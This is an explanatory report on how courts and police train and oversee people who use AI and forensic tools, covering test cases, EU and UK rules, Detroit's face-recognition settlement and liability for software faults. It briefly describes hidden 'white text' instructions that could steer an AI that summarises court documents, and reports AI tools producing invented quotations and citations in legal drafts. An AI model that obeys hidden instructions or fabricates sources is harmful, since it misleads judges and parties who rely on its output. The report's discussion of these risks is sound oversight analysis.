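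An agency should plant both errors and correct results among the cases it sends for review, because it needs to know how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reject correct results. It also needs enough planted cases to estimate these rates precisely. If a reviewer catches 15 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate is roughly 19% to 44%. Planted cases work best for fingerprint and face comparisons. They can't test predictions of a defendant's behaviour in the same way, because the outcome isn't known in advance, but a court could use practice files to test whether judges notice that a record contains someone else's missed court date.

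If judges must give reasons only for rejecting a tool's advice, agreeing is easier. Requiring reasons either way removes that advantage. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer errors from over-relying on automation when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The study supports accountability in general but did not test written reasons, which judges can easily reduce to a standard paragraph.

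The records may be more useful to the agency than to the reviewer. If judges often cite an out-of-state address when they override a score, the court can check whether defendants with such addresses missed more hearings. It could then tell the judges what it found or stop showing them the address.

**Sending reviewers the doubtful cases.** The agency can also send the reviewer only the doubtful cases. In the opening example, suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases are doubtful because models conflict or image quality is poor, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. The error rate among them is 20%, so the reviewer's ratio has to exceed only 4 for review to reduce errors. With the same skill as before, she would correct 12 errors and add about 6, which would lower the total from 50 to about 44, whereas reviewing all 1,000 cases raised it to 73. But the ten errors among the other 800 cases would go unreviewed,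 so people in that group would still need a way to request a check.

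## How are judges, examiners and police trained, and who answers for errors?

Agencies can test their reviewers with planted errors, but lawmakers usually require training instead. When a trained person still accepts a wrong result, older rules on evidence, disclosure and professional discipline determine who has to answer for it.

### What the rules require

In the EU, Article 4 of the AI Act applies to all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use a system and recognise its risks. The July 2026 amendment softened this requirement. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must take measures to support AI literacy but do not have to achieve a particular result. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that they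 need not guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level.

A police force might therefore comply with Article 4 by showing its officers a short video. Article 26 is stricter and requires competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems, but the amendment postponed it to December 2027 for court and police tools. The act sets fines for breaches of Article 26 but not of Article 4, and it lets each country decide to what extent public bodies can be fined.

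Italy's Law 132/2025, which reserves decisions for judges, also requires the justice minister to promote AI courses when planning judges' training and to arrange training for administrative staff. The judges' courses must cover digital skills and the benefits and risks of AI. The law does not require judges to pass a test. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published guidelines for courts in 2025 that also call for training, but they are not binding. In an earlier UNESCO survey of people who work in justice systems, 44% had used AI tools for work, and only 9% said their organisation had provided training or guidelines.

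In England, the Forensic Science Regulator's code has had statutory force since October 2023. It requires a forensic laboratory to show that its staff are competent and its methods valid, and to keep checking both. A court may take a breach into account, though a breach does not by itself make anyone liable. The regulator can also order a laboratory to stop work that puts justice at risk.

Guidance for judges in England and Wales, last revised on 31 October 2025, tells them to understand what an AI tool can and cannot do before using it. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance accepts AI for summarising long texts and for administrative tasks but warns against using it for legal research and analysis. Hogan Lovells highlights a new warning about "white text", which a computer can read but a person cannot see. A party could use it to hide instructions in a document that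 a judge asks an AI model to summarise.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, adds rules for pilots, training and oversight. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that the statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023, and said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. Limiting its use to such cases is sensible, because a judge who doesn't know the answer has to do the research anyway to check the output.

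US federal judges have interim guidance dated 31 July 2025. The courts have not published it, but the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) summarised it in a letter to the Senate. The guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI, recommends independent verification of all AI output, and reminds judges that they are accountable for work done with AI. It leaves judges to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. The task force behind the guidance has made 30 recommendations, including the guidance itself, and is studying probation and pretrial services, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

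Most of this guidance concerns judges' own use of generative assistants. A judge could follow all of it and still misread a likelihood ratio or risk score that someone else produced.

### How much training do people get?

Agencies have often introduced tools before training staff to use them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied seven law enforcement agencies that used outside face recognition services between October 2019 and March 2022. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that all seven began using the services without requiring any training, and that six of them ran about 60,000 searches while they had no training requirement. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 staff who had used one service had completed the training, although officials had told colleagues responsible for ethics and privacy that certain staff had to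 take it.

The agencies have acted on many of the findings. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023. Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the immigration service, now checks that staff have completed training before giving them an account, and reviews the accounts every year. GAO has closed seven of its ten recommendations, and the three still open concern privacy. The follow-up shows that the agencies changed their rules, but it doesn't show whether trained agents make fewer mistakes.

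Judges get little training in AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, 112 of whom responded. More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their work, though only 22% did so weekly or daily. Court administrators had offered no AI training to 45.5% of respondents, and another 15.7% were unsure whether any had been offered. Three-quarters of the judges who were offered training took it, so the shortage seems to come more from a lack of available training than from unwillingness to attend. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are rough.

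The National Center for State Courts knew of no state court system that required judges to take AI training, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

### Detroit's new rules

The most detailed police training duties come from a lawsuit that Robert Williams brought against the city of Detroit, its police chief and a detective after his wrongful arrest. He alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had neither a policy on face recognition nor training in its dangers, according to ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The city agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, but did not admit liability.

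The agreement, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), bans arrests based only on a face match and a line-up. Officers may run face searches only with still images, and only when investigating serious violent crimes or the most serious type of home burglary. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve any lead, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest in writing before it is made.

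The lead report must show the original image, any edits, and features such as poor light that make the result less reliable. It must also give the number and dates of other photographs of the same person in the database. If the software picked out an old photograph of that person but not three newer ones, that counts against the match. Officers have to attach the report to any request for a warrant, so a magistrate can now see much of what Williams said the detective had left out.

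Detroit's line-up rules are meant to keep witnesses from identifying a suspect who merely looks like the offender. Before a line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the face match links the suspect to the crime. Only someone who saw the offender in person may view the line-up, and the officer who presents the photographs must not know which one shows the suspect.

Detectives must learn how a search works, which photographs the database contains, how image quality affects accuracy, and why a match is not an identification. They must also learn that studies have found the technology less accurate for people with darker skin. The city had a year to train the detectives and supervisors in units that use face recognition, and all sworn officers cover the policy in their annual training. The agreement does not require the city to test whether officers can apply what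 they learned.

The lead report gives the number of candidates the search produced but does not identify them. The police must give the report to the prosecutor, so the defence depends on the prosecutor to pass it on. The department has to keep its audit trail for only a year, and the court's power to enforce the agreement ends in June 2028. Despite these gaps, the rules that require independent evidence should prevent more wrongful arrests than the training, because they still work when a detective misjudges a face.

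### Does training work?

Courses in comparing faces have a poor record. In 2019, Alice Towler and colleagues reviewed 11 professional courses and tested some of them by measuring people's accuracy before and after. Courses lasting an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, yet 93% of trainees believed they had improved. A three-day course produced small gains on some tests but not others. Short courses may therefore do harm if they make officers more willing to overrule a colleague's doubts without making them more accurate.

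More specific instruction has worked better. In a 2021 study, Towler and colleagues told novices to concentrate on ears and on marks such as scars and freckles, the features that expert examiners find most useful. The six-minute lesson improved accuracy by 6%, about half of the experts' advantage over untrained people. Bethany Growns and colleagues tested a similar idea with fingerprints in 2022, in three experiments with 551 people. A short lesson on looking for statistically rare features improved the performance of both novices and working examiners. Such gains in a test may fade, or may not carry over to dark and blurred images from real cases.

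Courts also need people who can interpret numbers. In a survey of 400 US state judges published in 2001, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues found that only about 4% showed a clear understanding of what an error rate is, although judges are supposed to consider it under *Daubert*. Few studies have directly tested whether statistics courses improve judges' rulings.

There is better evidence for changing how experts present the numbers. In an experiment reported in 2000, Ulrich Hoffrage and colleagues gave law students and legal professionals the same DNA evidence both as probabilities and as counts of people, such as "10 out of every 10 million men". With probabilities, 13% of the professionals and about 1% of the students worked out the chance that the defendant was the source. With counts, the figures rose to 68% and 44%. Guilty verdicts fell from 45% to 32% among the professionals and from 55%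 to 33% among the students.

This change of wording is much cheaper than training every judge. However, a count works better for a simple DNA match than for a likelihood ratio from a complex mixture, because the software does not calculate that ratio by counting matching people.

Attendance records are therefore weak evidence of competence. An agency would learn more by testing what people can do after the course, using practice files:

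| What the person should be able to do | Practice case | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| State what the output means | A DNA report gives a likelihood ratio of 10,000 | The findings are 10,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did. This is not the probability that he contributed. |
| Name the tool's tested limits | The laboratory tested its software on mixtures of up to three people | Those tests do not support using it on a mixture of four |
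| Recognise an input outside those limits | A dark image shows half a face | Refuse the search and write down why |
| Record a reasoned disagreement | A risk score counts a missed court date, but the file contains a hospital letter | Record the score, the letter, the decision and how the letter affected it |

As with planted test cases, the files should include sound results too. Someone who fails should not use the tool until they pass. For face comparison, an agency may gain more by choosing people who are already good at it than by training everyone.

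### Who answers for one wrong result?

Suppose a coding fault makes a DNA program overstate the likelihood ratio for some four-person mixtures. An examiner reports a ratio of two million when the correct figure is 300, and a jury convicts. Three years later the developer finds the fault. The table lists what each person or body should do and what can happen if they don't. Some of these duties are set by law and others by professional standards, and the details differ between countries.

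| Who | What to record | What to disclose or correct | Sanction or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Versions, tests and reported faults | Warn every laboratory, say which results the fault affects and release a correction | Mostly lost sales or a claim by the laboratory for breach of contract |
| Laboratory | Program version, settings and validation results | Find the affected cases, rerun them and withdraw wrong reports | Loss of accreditation, or in England an order from the regulator |
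| Examiner | Choices, reasons and every run | Correct the report and tell the court if the opinion changes | Cross-examination, discipline, or prosecution for deliberate lies |
| Prosecutor | What the laboratory supplied and what the defence received | Give the defence material that helps it, including news of the fault | A new trial or professional discipline, but rarely damages |
| Judge | Reasons for admitting the evidence | Reconsider the ruling if a party brings new evidence | Appeal or a misconduct complaint, but no damages |

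The examiner could hardly have noticed the fault before it was known, because two million is an ordinary result. The laboratory could have found it only by testing similar mixtures. It would bear much of the blame if it had ignored odd results from such tests, or had never tested four-person mixtures. The developer had the best chance of preventing the error, but the convicted man has no contract with it and may struggle to sue it. Williams's lawsuit did not name the company that supplied the face recognition software.

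When a developer finds a fault in its system, everyone else depends on the developer to warn them. The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a laboratory that discovers faulty work to assess how serious it is and, where necessary, notify the customer. The customer is usually the police or the prosecutor, so a convicted person learns of the fault only if the police or prosecutor pass on the warning.

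In the United States, a prosecutor who withholds favourable evidence violates the defendant's constitutional rights under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), but a 1976 Supreme Court ruling protects prosecutors from paying damages for how they conduct a case. *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) shows how hard it is to hold their office responsible instead. Prosecutors in New Orleans had not disclosed a laboratory report showing that a robber's blood type differed from John Thompson's. Thompson spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row. A jury awarded him $14 million because the office had failed to train its prosecutors in their duty to disclose. The Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four, because Thompson had not proved a pattern of similar violations that would have shown the office it needed to train them.

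That ruling weakens the incentive to train people before something goes wrong, because an office may escape liability for its first serious failure even if training could have prevented it. Detroit's settlement created real duties partly because the city chose to negotiate.

### When judges make the mistake

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders after their assistants had used generative AI. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. MeriTalk reported that his order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to declarations by four people who had no connection with the case. He replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for a correction. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case on 30 June and withdrew it after a defence lawyer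 pointed out errors on 22 July.

The public learned the cause only in October, after Senator Charles Grassley wrote to both judges. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search assistant, to help draft the order. Neals (2025) reported that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Both judges said an early draft had been published before the usual checks. Neals had already banned his staff from using generative AI for research and drafting, but had not put the ban in writing.

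Both judges changed their procedures. Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened his review of drafts. Wingate now has a second law clerk check every draft, and staff attach printed copies of every case the draft cites. The printed copies will expose an invented precedent, but they would not have revealed the four mistaken declarations, which the second clerk has to catch by comparing the draft with the case file.

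The judges were less open about the original orders. Grassley had asked them to put the flawed versions back on the public record, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Both declined, arguing that people might mistakenly rely on them. A label such as "withdrawn, do not cite" would have met that concern and let anyone see what had gone wrong. Neals's final opinion noted that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft, but the note, as quoted in his letter, did not mention AI. Wingate had earlier described the mistakes as "clerical".

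Lawyers have faced harsher treatment for similar errors. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course after finding seven false or misrepresented quotations in a brief (The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). A law clerk had caught other invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it.

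Neither Wingate nor Neals mentioned being penalized. Judges could not decide cases independently if they could be punished for their rulings, but checking that a quoted document exists is not a matter of judicial opinion. Courts could protect independence and still require a judge to state publicly, within days, that an AI tool contributed to an error, what the error affected and how the judge corrected it. Wingate and Neals eventually gave much of this information, but only because a senator asked.

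### Reopening past cases

Unlike a flawed order, a fault in a tool can affect thousands of cases, many of them long closed. In 2019 Danish police discovered errors in software that converted phone companies' records into evidence of where people had been. Prosecutors stopped using the data in court for two months, ordered a review of more than 10,000 cases going back to 2012, and released 32 prisoners while the review continued. By contrast, Britain's Post Office kept defending its Horizon software.

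Detroit's settlement required a similar review of past cases. The police had 180 days to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a face search came before an arrest or a warrant. If they found no independent evidence, or only a line-up, they had to notify the prosecutor. The agreement does not require them to notify the person they arrested.

The legal duty to reopen a case often depends on how strongly the new information suggests innocence. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which states may adopt or alter, a prosecutor must act on new, credible evidence that creates a reasonable likelihood that a convicted person did not commit the crime. Evidence of a software fault may not meet that test. In the DNA example, the corrected ratio of 300 still favours the prosecution, although a jury might not have convicted on it. The English rule suits such cases better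 because it requires prosecutors and police to disclose material that might cast doubt on the safety of a conviction.

Neither duty helps unless the laboratory can identify the affected cases. It needs to be able to search its files by program version, sample type and settings, and to rerun the original data. Detroit's one-year minimum for audit records and the EU's six-month minimum for logs would both be too short in the example, where the fault came to light after three years. Agencies should keep these records at least until the sentence and any appeal have ended.

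The laboratory should also notify the convicted person or his lawyer directly, because the police and prosecutor have an interest in keeping the conviction. He would then need legal help and a new analysis, which few prisoners can afford. Even if he wins his appeal after three years in prison, he may not receive compensation. Since 2014, the general scheme in England and Wales has required a new fact that shows beyond reasonable doubt that the person did not commit the offence, and a fall in the likelihood ratio from two million to 300 cannot show that.
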